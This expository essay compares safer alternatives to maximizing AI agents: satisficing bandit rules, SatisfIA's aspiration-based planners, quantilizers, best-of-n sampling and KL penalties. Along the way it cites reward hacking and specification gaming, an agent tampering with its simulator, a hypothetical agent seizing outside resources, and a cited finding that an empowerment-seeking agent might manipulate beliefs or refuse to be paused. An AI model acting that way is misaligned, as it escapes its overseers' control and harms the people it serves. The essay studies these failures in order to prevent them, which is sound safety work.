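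At 0.55, only B is good enough, so finding an acceptable machine is the same as finding the best one. Shinriki and colleagues call a level halfway between the best and second-best machines "optimal", because the total loss compared with always playing the best machine then stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent plays. But setting this level requires knowing roughly how good the best machine is before the agent starts, and an agent that satisfices at this level is in effect maximizing.

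At a threshold of 0.9, neither machine is good enough, and the rule favours machines that the agent has tried less. As B's share of the tries grows, B's value falls, and the agent goes back to A. If the averages in the example are the true payout rates, the agent ends up playing A about 43% of the time and B about 57%, and never settles on either. It gets about 43 fewer payouts per 1,000 tries than it would by always playing B.

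Shinriki and colleagues tested this with eight machines in 1,000 simulated games. When they set the level at 1.0, which practically no machine could reach, the basic rule's losses kept growing at a constant rate.

A rival method called SAT-UCB, which Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner published in 2022, reacts differently. When a machine's average reaches the level, SAT-UCB chooses among the acceptable machines. Otherwise it uses a standard maximizing method, which adds an uncertainty bonus to each machine's average and picks the machine with the highest total. If the level is too high, SAT-UCB therefore behaves like a maximizer. This helps it win at slot machines, but a designer who chose a satisficer for safety would lose the restraint by setting the level slightly too high.

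Regret, the usual measure of success, is a maximizer's measure because it compares an agent's results with those of always making the best choice. In the example, the contented agent that stays with A loses 100 payouts per 1,000 tries compared with always playing B, more than twice as many as the agent that never settles. Yet it meets its goal on average. Michel and colleagues proposed a measure that counts only shortfalls from the goal, under which the contented agent loses nothing. Shinriki and colleagues used ordinary regret so that they could compare satisficers with maximizers.

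They also tested a version of the rule that lowers its level when the evidence suggests the level is out of reach. With the machines in the example, this version would lower its level from 0.9 to about 0.62. As it gathered more evidence that A was worse, the level would fall towards 0.6, the average payout of B. In the simulations with an impossible level, this version lost less than both the basic rule and an improved version of SAT-UCB. But an agent whose level settles at the best option's average payout is hard to tell from a maximizer.

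Ito and colleagues use a neural network to estimate the payouts, so the rule can handle more complicated choices, such as what to recommend to a particular user. The designer still supplies the level, and none of these methods can determine how much is enough for the people the agent serves.

### Wants that rise as they are met

The agent with an impossible level resembles a person driven by tanha, since it keeps moving between options and none of them meets its level. But the cause is different. The agent's level stays at 0.9, and it would stop looking if it found a machine whose rewards reached that level, whereas King Mandhatu, in Payutto's story, wanted more each time he got what he wanted.

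Selten's first rule is closer to the story because it raises a level whenever the decision-maker has room to do better. Under this rule, a very capable agent's levels would keep rising, like the aspirations of Simon's organisms. If the workshop agent applied the rule to its required chance of success, it would end up requiring a chance it could reach only by seizing outside resources. A designer who uses Selten's rules for a powerful agent should probably leave out the first one or cap each level.

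Under the formula for risk-sensitive satisficing, aiming higher also makes abandoned options look better to the agent, a pattern a Buddhist might associate with craving. Shinriki and colleagues show that the formula is equivalent to estimating a machine's payout as a mixture of its record and the level S, with more weight on S the smaller the machine's share of the tries. In one simulation, the agent stopped using a machine that paid only 20% of the time. Its estimate for that machine gradually drifted back up to 0.6, the level it was aiming for, although the agent had forgotten none of the machine's results. If the agent had aimed for 0.9, the estimate would have drifted towards 0.9. Shinriki and colleagues suggest testing whether animals do the same, but they don't mention craving.

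Lowering a level is not always contentment either. On Payutto's account, a contented person gives up artificial wants but keeps the desire for well-being. A rule that lowers levels according to what is available can't distinguish between the two, so it would lower the standard for clean water in a polluted town just as it would lower the standard for luxury cars. Hegelich and colleagues' fixed minimums prevent this for the goals that have them, but someone has to decide which goals get a minimum.

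Bhutan's researchers raised the income cut-off broadly in line with prices, so it does not rise just because people have become richer. When the government changed its official poverty line in 2022, they kept a version of the old one so that the results would stay comparable. They were less strict about the index as a whole. After nobody met all 72 conditions in 2008, they cut the number to 33 and required people to meet only two-thirds of them. This was sensible, because a government can't use a test that everyone fails to decide whom to help. But an agent that could revise its own test in this way could always avoid failing by making the test easier.

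For that reason, Hegelich and colleagues have the operator supply the starting levels, the minimums and the order of priorities, and they keep these separate from the agent's assessment of the facts. The part of Bartleby-1.2 that rates each option for speed or security does not receive the operator's priorities, so changing those priorities can't change an option's security rating. The separation would not stop an agent from tampering with its instruments, as Marklund and colleagues' grid agent did with its simulator, but it lets an operator check whether a plan passed because it was safe or because the required level had dropped.

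## Agents that aim for a target range

Bhutan's cut-offs and Selten's minimum levels each set only a lower bound on a measure, so an agent can exceed them by any amount. The SatisfIA project designs agents whose targets can also have an upper bound. Jobst Heitzig leads the project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), with about 15 part-time volunteers. PIK's *The SatisfIA project* gives the example of an AI that manages the climate and must keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. An aspiration set is such a range for the expected totals of one or more measures.

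*Aspiration-based designs 1: informal introduction* argues that people may never write a function that is safe to maximize, because philosophers and welfare economists have never agreed on one that captures everything that matters. The project therefore assumes that a powerful agent should not maximize any function of the state of the world. It defines a maximizer as an agent that takes an objective, runs an optimization algorithm on it, and does whatever ranks highest. The definition specifies this procedure because someone can construct a function that any given behaviour maximizes, so a definition based on behaviour alone would cover every agent.

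A satisficer still treats more as better but stops once it has enough. An aspiration-based agent doesn't treat more as better, so it could target something like a patient's body mass, where too much and too little are both bad. This partly answers Armstrong's worry that satisficers might rewrite themselves into maximizers, because a maximizer would overshoot the target range. The project acknowledges that the agent could still build a maximizer to do part of the work, and leaves a rule against this for later.

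### Hitting a target on average

In the simplest version, the agent has one measure and must make its expected total equal a target value. *Aspiration-based designs 2: formal framework, basic algorithm* explains this with a household robot that fetches apples. The market sells packs of three, and the robot can buy one pack or two. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which has a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes.

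The robot first works backwards from the end of the day to find the lowest and highest expected totals that each choice allows. These are the feasibility ranges.

| Choice | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the target is 2.5 apples. Walking brings too many and staying at home too few, so the robot can choose between them at random, walking with a probability of 5/6. If it walks, its new target is 3, the closest value to 2.5 that it can reach by walking, and it buys one pack.

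The robot could also take public transport, since its target of 2.5 lies in the range from 2 to 4, a quarter of the way up. It keeps this relative position at the next step. If it reaches the market, where it can get between 3 and 6 apples, its target becomes 3.75, again a quarter of the way up, and it buys two packs with probability 1/4. If it arrives too late, it gets nothing. Its average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples.

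The post proves that the expected total always equals the target exactly if the target lies within the feasibility range at the start and the agent's model of the world is correct. The proof works backwards from the last step. At each state, the agent chooses actions with probabilities that make their targets average out to the state's target, and carrying the relative position forward preserves that average whatever happens next.

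An agent could also meet the guarantee by choosing once, with the right odds, between pushing the measure as high as possible and pushing it as low as possible. The post gives the example of a climate agent that might toss a weighted coin between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, because the average temperature across the two outcomes would be on target. SatisfIA's agents are supposed to avoid this by preferring intermediate actions, but the guarantee does not require them to.

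### When the average is not enough

The same problem arises on a smaller scale. Suppose a household asks its agent to secure 6 sacks of rice a year. The agent freely picks one candidate deal, which brings 9 sacks, and then finds a second that brings 3 to offset the excess. It chooses between them at random, with equal probability, so the household receives 6 sacks on average but never exactly 6.

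Whether this matters depends on what the household can store. The project's apple-buying family eats 21 apples a week and keeps about 5 in reserve, so it orders 26 minus whatever is left. After a poor week it orders more, and the stock stays near its intended level if the apples keep and the swings are small. A family with no stored rice and no money to buy more goes hungry the first time it gets 3 sacks. Even with 3 sacks in reserve, two bad years in a row would leave it short, and there is a one in four chance that the first two years are both bad.

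Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that lead to a low variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The agent can compute the variance step by step from the expected square of the total. For the deals worth 9 and 3, the expected square is (81 + 9)/2 = 45, and subtracting the square of the average, 36, leaves a variance of 9. A version that needs less computation looks only one step ahead and prefers actions whose targets are close to the current target. The table shows the results for different pairs of deals.

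| Free choice | Counteracting choice | Chance of the free choice | Variance | Chance of fewer than 6 sacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 2/3 | 18 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 3 | 1/2 | 9 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 5 | 1/4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 7 | 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 | None needed | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lower variance is generally better for the family, but it is not quite what they need. The mixture in the third row has much lower variance than the one in the second, yet it falls short more often, though only by one sack. The mixture in the first row has the fewest short years of the four, but in those years there is no rice at all.

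A better way to protect the family is to measure whether the year is short. Dima and colleagues note that a measure can score 1 if some event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so that its expected total is the probability of the event. If the family adds the requirement that the chance of getting fewer than 6 sacks be at most 5%, the agent has to reject all four mixtures, and only the deal for exactly 6 sacks remains.

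### Several measures at once

Adding that measure turns the target into a region in two dimensions. Dima and colleagues allow any number of measures, and the agent never converts them into a common score. The designer builds any trade-off into the shape of the region. The region must be bounded and convex, meaning that any average of two acceptable results is also acceptable. Convexity is necessary because the agent meets its targets by mixing actions.

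*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) expresses Simon's idea of a separate level for each measure in the language of a computer proof checker. It counts a result as acceptable if it exceeds the level for every measure. This definition sets no upper limits, so they have to be added before the acceptable results can serve as one of these aspiration sets.

An agent with one measure needs only the ends of each feasibility range, but with several measures the feasible region may have a huge number of corners, so the agent works inside a simpler shape. With two measures, it finds three complete policies, called reference policies, whose expected totals form a triangle around an acceptable point. It can achieve any point in the triangle by mixing the three policies. With three measures it needs four policies, and so on. Each action also gets a triangle, whose corners are the expected totals from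 taking that action first and then following each reference policy.

At every step the agent does the following:

1. For each corner of the current triangle, it lists the actions whose triangles touch the line from the centre of the aspiration set to that corner.
2. It picks one action from each list, and one more from all available actions without restriction.
3. For each of these actions, it slides a copy of the aspiration set into the action's triangle, shrinking the copy if necessary.
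4. It finds probabilities that keep the mixture of the copies inside the current aspiration set and make the unrestricted choice as likely as possible.
5. It draws an action, memorizes the matching copy as its new aim, and acts. When it sees where it has ended up, it shifts and shrinks the aim again to fit the new triangle.

As an invented example, suppose the target is an average of 6 sacks of rice and 4 crates of vegetables, and each action has a fixed result.

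| Action | Rice | Vegetables | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted choice | 9 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Towards the first corner | 3 | 7 | 1/4 |
| Towards the second corner | 3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Towards the third corner | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The average is 6 and 4, as required. The fourth action gets no probability because it misses the target in the same direction as the unrestricted action. Dima and colleagues prove that suitable probabilities always exist, because the corners surround the target and can offset a miss in any direction.

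Shrinking the set more lets the agent give its unrestricted choice more weight now, because a smaller copy fits more easily, but it leaves fewer acceptable totals for later. One of the paper's schedules uses up the agent's freedom evenly and finishes with a single target point. Instead of shrinking the set, the agent could cut off whatever sticks out of the triangle. This keeps the sets larger, but each cut adds sides to the shape, which probably slows the computation.

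Before it starts acting, the agent has to evaluate the reference policies, which takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. Dima and colleagues have not proved how many candidate policies the agent must try. In 1,000 simulations for each number of measures d from one to eight, the average was below 2d + 1, so an agent with three measures needed fewer than seven tries on average. While the agent is acting, the computing time per step does not depend on the number of states. It grows in proportion to the number of actions and, for the simplest shapes, with at most the fourth power of the number of measures.

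The computation required is modest for a small model. But the test environments, with two actions and two possible outcomes at each of ten steps, already had 4¹⁰ end states, or about a million, and twenty steps would give about a trillion.

### Choosing among acceptable actions

The workshop agent shows why the unrestricted choice needs safety criteria. Suppose it aims for a chance of success between 0.95 and 0.99. Ordinary means give 0.99, so the agent has no reason to seize outside resources to improve its chances, as the maximizer did. But seizing them with probability 0.97, and otherwise doing nothing, gives an overall chance of about 0.97, which is also within the range, so the agent could still choose that plan.

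Dima and colleagues propose criteria for steering away from such plans without having to describe human values. One criterion, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. It is the highest Shannon entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, that any policy could give to the sequence of future states. Suppose one door leads to a room where the agent could bring about any one of 4 futures with certainty, and another leads to a control room where it could bring about any one of 64. The rooms have potentials of 2 bits and 6 bits, so the criterion favours the first. In the corridor outside, the potential is log₂(4 + 64), or about 6.1 bits.

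This is a rough measure of power, and it can miss the worst cases. A room with a single button that destroys the city has a potential of only 1 bit, because the agent can either press it or not, while a room with 64 harmless light switches can score far higher. Thorstad's Dreamland raises the same problem, because the number of possible futures is a poor guide to how much they matter.

The other main criterion is closeness to a default policy, perhaps learned by watching people do similar tasks. The agent compares its probability of taking an action with the default policy's. If both are one in three, the action adds nothing to the penalty. If the default policy's probability is instead one in a thousand, the action adds about 8.4 bits. This penalty would strongly discourage seizing a neighbour's warehouse, as long as the people in the data don't do that.

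Dima and colleagues advise against letting any of these criteria fully determine the action, because a safety score is also a proxy and pushing it to its extreme could have unintended consequences. They recommend combining the criteria into a loss by addition and choosing actions at random, with probability proportional to exp(−β × loss). They also consider randomness useful in itself, because an adequate action drawn at random is unlikely to be special in some harmful way.

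The number β sets how strongly the agent avoids losses. For three actions with losses of 1, 2 and 5, the probabilities are:

| β | Loss of 1 | Loss of 2 | Loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| 1 | 72% | 27% | 1.3% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

At β = 10 the agent is nearly a maximizer of its safety score. At β = 1 it takes the worst action only 1.3% of the time, but over 100 such choices it has a 74% chance of taking it at least once. If that action were catastrophic, the designer would want to forbid it outright, but someone would again have to recognize it in advance.

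### The New Theory farm as an aspiration set

The New Theory farm's calculation of enough rice and water fits this format well. Let r be the year's rice in kilograms, w the water available to the crops in cubic metres, s the rice sold, and q the chance that the family of six has less than 1,200 kg to eat. One possible aspiration set is:

- 1,200 ≤ r ≤ 1,500
- 10,000 ≤ w ≤ 12,000
- 0 ≤ s ≤ r − 1,200
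- 0 ≤ q ≤ 0.05

The lower limits for rice and water come from the plan. The upper limits and the 5% are invented, because the plan has no equivalent. Dima and colleagues' format requires a ceiling, since the set must be bounded, but the ceiling need not be meaningful. A designer could set it at the most the land can produce, and the agent would start out as a satisficer again.

Describing the farm this way also reveals a weakness in the original plan. Suppose a drought halves the harvest one year in ten. Five rai of paddy then yield 1,140 kg on average, below the limit. Planting a sixth rai with rice raises the average to 1,368 kg, but the harvest is still too small in 10% of years. The family can meet the last condition by storing its surplus of 240 kg in normal years. Two years' surplus covers the shortfall from one drought, so the family runs short only if a drought comes within two years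 of the last one, which happens in about 2% of years.

Some parts of SEP survive the translation better than others.

| SEP or the farm plan | In the aspiration set | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Upper and lower limits | A reason for each upper limit |
| Resilience | Enough water, and few short years | Protection against shocks nobody listed |
| Eat before selling | s ≤ r − 1,200 | The rule holds only on average |
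| Plant less rice in a drought | Nothing | A second set for dry years |
| Reasonableness | A measure for each known consequence | Consequences nobody measured |
| Knowledge | The agent's model of the world | A way to get the model right |
| Integrity | Nothing | Honesty and care for others |

Because the rule about selling compares averages, the agent could sell rice that the family needs in a lean year if it kept more than enough in a good one. Only the limit on q discourages this.

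The drought rule is harder to include. Dima and colleagues' guarantee holds only if at least part of the aspiration set is achievable. When the reservoir is empty and no plan can reach 1,200 kg, the agent needs a separate instruction about which level to lower, as under Selten's rules.

### Can such an agent be exploited?

Some alignment researchers doubt that a highly capable agent would keep aiming for a target range. If its choices violate the axioms of expected utility theory, they argue, a trader can offer it a series of deals that it accepts one at a time but that together are certain to leave it worse off. Decision theorists call this a money pump. A capable agent would presumably correct itself to stop the losses and end up maximizing a single utility function.

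The agent with a target of 6 sacks violates the axioms. It rejects a guaranteed 9 sacks and a guaranteed 3, yet accepts a coin toss between them. No utility function over the outcomes can produce this pattern, because the expected utility of the toss is halfway between the utilities of 9 and 3 and so cannot exceed both.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply to the most extensive version of the exploitation argument, by Gustafsson. Gustafsson's argument begins with the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to be able to rank any two options. Suppose a farmer can't rank a full barn against a full pond. The farmer swaps the barn for the pond, which is no worse, and then swaps the pond for a barn with one sack missing, which is no worse than the pond. The two swaps leave the farmer one sack short. But as Thornley pointed out, this can't happen to an agent that refuses any offer worse than something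 it has already turned down. Such a farmer would refuse the barn with a sack missing, having already given up a full one. Petersen later turned this into a formal rule and showed that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

The reply only partly fits the rice agent. The coin toss violates a different axiom, independence, which concerns how preferences carry over to gambles. Gustafsson's argument for independence relies on completeness, so it loses a premise if completeness is dropped, but that alone doesn't show that traders can't exploit the rice agent. They could exploit a forgetful version. If the toss came up 9, it would have too much rice and might pay to toss again, and it might also pay after a 3 because it would have too little.

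Dima and colleagues don't discuss exploitation, but their algorithm contains a defence against it. Once the agent has drawn the 9-sack deal, it stores 9 as its new aim, so it has no reason to pay for another toss. It can still be exploited through anything it doesn't measure. If its aspiration set covers rice but not money, a trader could repeatedly charge it a small fee to swap one acceptable deal for another. Including money in the set, with a lower limit, would cap the expected loss.

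Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that even if the exploitation argument worked, capable agents might not maximize, because maximizing most utility functions is computationally intractable. People who try to write maximizers often don't produce them either. Hegelich and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Rosenfeld and Kraus of 98 programs written by computer science students for two optimization problems. The students' grades depended on performance, and they could use as much computing power as they wanted, but none of the programs computed the exact optimum. Judges found that about three-quarters of the programs worked through goals in order of urgency, stopped at a satisfactory level, and lowered that level when necessary. This is evidence about human programmers, though, and a much more capable AI might compute the optimum.

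There is also a case for agents without one overall utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that an assistant adding up its rewards across all its tasks has an incentive to talk its user into giving it easier ones. An aspiration-based agent that handles each task separately has no running total to increase.

An agent that doesn't follow the axioms can still be harmful. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an AI guided by heuristics, with no consistent utility function, could still seek power to a dangerous degree. Whether an aspiration-based agent would do so depends on its aspiration set and how it chooses among acceptable actions.

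### Learning versions and later work

SatisfIA began with agents that learn by trial and error, but switched to planning after problems with that approach. In *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, Dumas and Heitzig (2023) adapted Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns to estimate the future reward of each action. At every step, their first version aimed for the same fraction λ of the way from its worst action to its best. This made the overall result hard to predict. In one small environment the average return was 20λ², so an agent with λ set to one half earned on average 5 out of a possible 20.

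Their next version carried a target from step to step, much like the apple-buying robot. It worked fairly well on slot-machine problems but poorly in more complex settings, including a grid that the agent only had to cross. It struggled because aiming for a target requires more accurate estimates than maximizing does. Suppose two actions are actually worth 9 and 3, but the agent has learned values of 6 and 2. A maximizer still picks the right action. An agent with a target of 6 also picks the first action, because its estimate matches the target exactly, but it gets 9 instead.

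In training on the slot machines, the agents at first underestimated what they could earn, chose the highest-paying actions and overshot. They later learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of each episode. A farm agent that behaved this way would leave rice in the field after a good start to the season. Dumas and Heitzig got more stable results from a simpler rule, which subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. Under that rule, the agent aims for less even after good luck, and it can be left with a target that no action can meet. Carrying the relative position forward avoids both problems but requires accurate estimates of what the agent can earn.

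Dima and colleagues report preliminary experiments suggesting that learning can work for a single measure, and they expect it to be feasible for several. An earlier learning method for convex targets appears to need up to 100 times as many passes to make its error ten times smaller. Dima and colleagues hope their method would need only about 2d + 1 passes.

Other researchers have also passed aspiration levels from state to state, but for a different purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024), the designer sets one overall target and the agent works out an aspiration level for each state. As in risk-sensitive satisficing, this level determines when the agent stops exploring. After that, the agent keeps choosing the action with the highest value, with no upper limit on that value.

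Heitzig's work has since moved towards a different kind of goal. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an agent that tries to keep people able to achieve whatever they might want. Someone who can attain any one of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits of power. The agent combines people's scores in a way that favours the least powerful. With the inequality parameter set to 1, two people with 3 bits each give a combined score of 2, while one person with 5 bits and another with 1 give about 0.9. The agent "softly" maximizes a long-term version of this score, so it is more likely, but never certain, to choose higher-scoring actions.

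The new goal resembles the interpretation of resilience that villagers should be able to manage without the agent. It also relaxes SatisfIA's original rule, because the agent now prefers some states of the world to others and its score has no upper limit. According to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which tested a similar objective in a small grid world, such an agent might sometimes manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to be paused if that increased people's measured power.

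Both the aspiration-based planner and Heitzig and Potham's agent assume a finite world in which no state ever recurs. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a state can include the date. Both also need a correct world model, which is a more serious limitation. If the deal that should bring 3 sacks brings none, the family's average falls from 6 to 4.5, and the proof does not cover this case.

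The project also assumes that engineers write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from anything the agent learns, so that they can check the rule's properties. *Aspiration-based designs 1* states that this excludes an agent consisting of a single large neural network. A language model that chooses its own actions is such an agent, and putting an aspiration in its instructions would not give it the algorithm.

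## Quantilizers, which sample from ordinary behaviour

A quantilizer avoids maximizing by limiting how far an agent may depart from what people ordinarily do. It needs no target range or hand-written planner, and developers can build a rough version from an existing language model. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the design in 2015. As MIRI explains, the agent starts from a base distribution, such as actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. It ranks these actions by expected proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. When q = 1, it imitates people, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that chooses among things a person might do.

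### The guarantee

The quantilizer drops every action below the cut-off and divides the probabilities of the rest by q, so that they add up to 1 again. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is or which actions cause it.

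Suppose people choose among 1,000 equally likely actions, one of which does 100 units of hidden harm. Ordinary behaviour then causes 100/1,000 = 0.1 units of harm on average. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the 100 actions that score highest on its proxy. If the harmful action is among them, the agent takes it with probability 1 in 100, so the expected harm is 1 unit. If the harmful action ranks lower, the agent never takes it. A maximizer causes the full 100 units if the harmful action scores highest, which can easily happen when the proxy is faulty.

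To weigh the drawback against the benefit, suppose also that the proxy scores are evenly spaced from 0.01 to 10 and that the bad action has the highest score.

| Agent | Average proxy score | Expected hidden cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 5.0 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10.0 | 10 | About 0 |
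| Maximizer | 10 | 100 | −90 |

The best q in this example is about 0.14. If the unseen harm from ordinary behaviour were 1 instead of 0.1, the best q would be about 0.45, and if it were 5, the agent should just imitate people. The best q therefore depends on how much unseen harm ordinary behaviour does. Designers rarely know this, so in practice they guess q.

A quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any rule with the same protection. The bound holds for every possible cost only if the agent makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as people do, because all the cost might lie in a single action. Within this limit, the agent maximizes its expected score by giving the top-scoring actions as much probability as it can, which is what a quantilizer does. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that some apparently similar designs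 lack this protection. For example, an agent that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human behaviour could take that action 1,000 times as often as people do.

MIRI presents quantilizing as a way to formalize satisficing. Quantilizing addresses Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer, as long as people rarely build one themselves. The same reasoning applies to the workshop agent. Suppose human managers would seize outside resources in one month out of 10,000. A 0.1-quantilizer would do so in at most one month out of 1,000, however high seizure scored on its proxy, but with q = 0.0001 it might do so every month.

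### When imitating or maximizing is better

Carey divides an agent's true performance into the proxy score and a hidden part that the designer left out. He assumes that people who demonstrate the task do reasonably well on the hidden part, losing no more than some amount k on average. The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on what the proxy could be missing.

| What the proxy may miss | Best guarantee |
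|---|---|
| Harms of any size, but only limited benefits | Quantilizing |
| Benefits of any size, but only limited harms | Maximizing or imitating, depending on the amounts |
| Harms and benefits of any size | Imitating |

Hidden benefits cause trouble because they can offset the hidden costs of other actions in the average. Suppose the 900 lower-ranked actions in the example each have a hidden benefit of 1, and the top 100 each have a hidden cost of 10. People still lose only 0.1 on average, but a 0.1-quantilizer now loses 10. MIRI lists a similar weakness, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A surgeon's or a finance minister's ordinary decisions are probably like this.

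Simple experiments show quantilizers' advantage over maximizing more clearly than their advantage over imitation. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put agents in a grid with one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and a corrupt tile that reported a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learning agent got stuck on the corrupt tile. A quantilizing agent's reported reward was about as high, but its true reward was far higher and varied much more between runs. This would be expected, since an agent that picks one of the high-scoring tiles at random and stays there earns an average of 0.45 with one goal tile and 0.72 with four, but earns nothing in runs where it picks the corrupt tile.

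Carey used people's recorded attempts at three tasks. In one, the agent had to drive a car out of a valley, but its proxy rewarded it for being far to the right, so the maximizer parked on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In another, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely.

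The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks. The hopping robot also did substantially better than an imitator when q was 0.01, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in Carey's abstract that they outperform the baselines is therefore too strong. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, where the hidden part could only be a loss. That guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and these agents had to learn an approximate one from a limited number of recordings.

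### Long sequences and rare successes

The bound weakens quickly when an agent quantilizes one decision at a time. Suppose a trading agent buys or sells one share a day, and human traders do either with equal probability. A 0.5-quantilizer can take whichever option scores higher every day, since each makes up half of ordinary behaviour. After 20 days it is certain to have followed one particular sequence of trades, which a human trader would have had about a one in a million chance of producing. If each day's harm depends only on that day's trade, the total expected harm is still at most twice the usual amount. But if the harm comes from the pattern, as it might when a long series of sales sets off a market crash, the expected harm can be about a million times the usual amount.

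The designer could instead have the agent quantilize whole plans. This restores the bound but leaves the agent little freedom. With q = 0.1, the agent can be at most ten times as likely as a person to choose any given year-long plan. If that factor is spread evenly over 365 days, each day's choice can be only 0.6% more likely than it would be for a person.

The limit on harmful actions applies to successful ones too, so a quantilizer can't reliably accomplish tasks that people almost never accomplish unless its guarantee against harm is very weak. If one in a billion ordinary research plans would cure a certain cancer, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a one in 100 million chance of finding a cure. To succeed half the time, it would need a q of about two in a billion, and the guarantee would then allow 500 million times the ordinary harm. A quantilizer is better suited to work that people already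 do fairly well, such as keeping a workshop supplied.

### Picking the best of several answers

Developers of language models often use best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers, a second model trained to predict human preferences (a reward model) scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. An answer can be chosen only if the model writes it, so its chance of being chosen is at most n times its chance of being a single sample. Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit on expected harm as a 0.1-quantilizer. Its chosen answer scores slightly lower, ranking on average at about the 91st percentile of the model's answers, compared with the 95th for the quantilizer. To get the quantilizer's result, a developer could draw 100 answers and pick one of the ten best at random.

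A large n loosens the guarantee and can reduce accuracy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model answer school mathematics questions and used a reward model to choose from n answers to each. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% when n reached 512. On a harder set of varied reasoning tasks, where the reward model was less useful, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

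In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. The more answers the reward model scores, the more likely it is to have overrated the winner. They prove that for best-of-n and several related methods, true quality either keeps moving in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. They call this theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", though it also allows quality to keep improving however large n gets. When quality rises and then falls, there is a single best n, which their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores.

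A designer could choose q by the same method. This provides a way to find the right amount of optimization, which Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' law does not. The method works for school mathematics, where checking a sample of answers is easy, but it would not help with a catastrophe that happens once in a million actions, because the sample would almost certainly not contain one.

Yu and colleagues penalized unusual answers instead of drawing fewer answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers, and subtracted the network's prediction error from each answer's score. The error is large for unusual answers, so they lose points. With this penalty, accuracy on the school mathematics stayed at 81.1% with 512 answers. On the harder reasoning tasks, choosing answers by the combined score gave only 11.0%, while ignoring the reward model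 and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1%. When the reward model is this poor, staying close to ordinary behaviour can work better than balancing it against the reward model's score.

### Penalties for straying from a reference model

Developers also train models directly on the reward model's scores, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this training. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate the divergence, they divide each answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the reference model, take the logarithm, and average the result over the answers the new model gives.

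This penalty is an average, so it can stay small while a few answers become enormously more likely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this matters when the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a given score falls slowly as that score rises. Suppose the reference model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t². A new model gives answers above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the old one. Its average score rises by more than 10 whatever t is.

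| Score threshold t | Chance in the reference model | Chance in the new model | Times likelier | KL divergence | Rényi divergence (order 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.08 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 0.00015 | 4.6 |

In the last row, the new model gains its extra reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model. If the extreme scores are errors in the reward model, that extra reward doesn't benefit people. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A 0.1-quantilizer could not gain reward this way, because it can't make any answer more than ten times as likely as it was in the original model.

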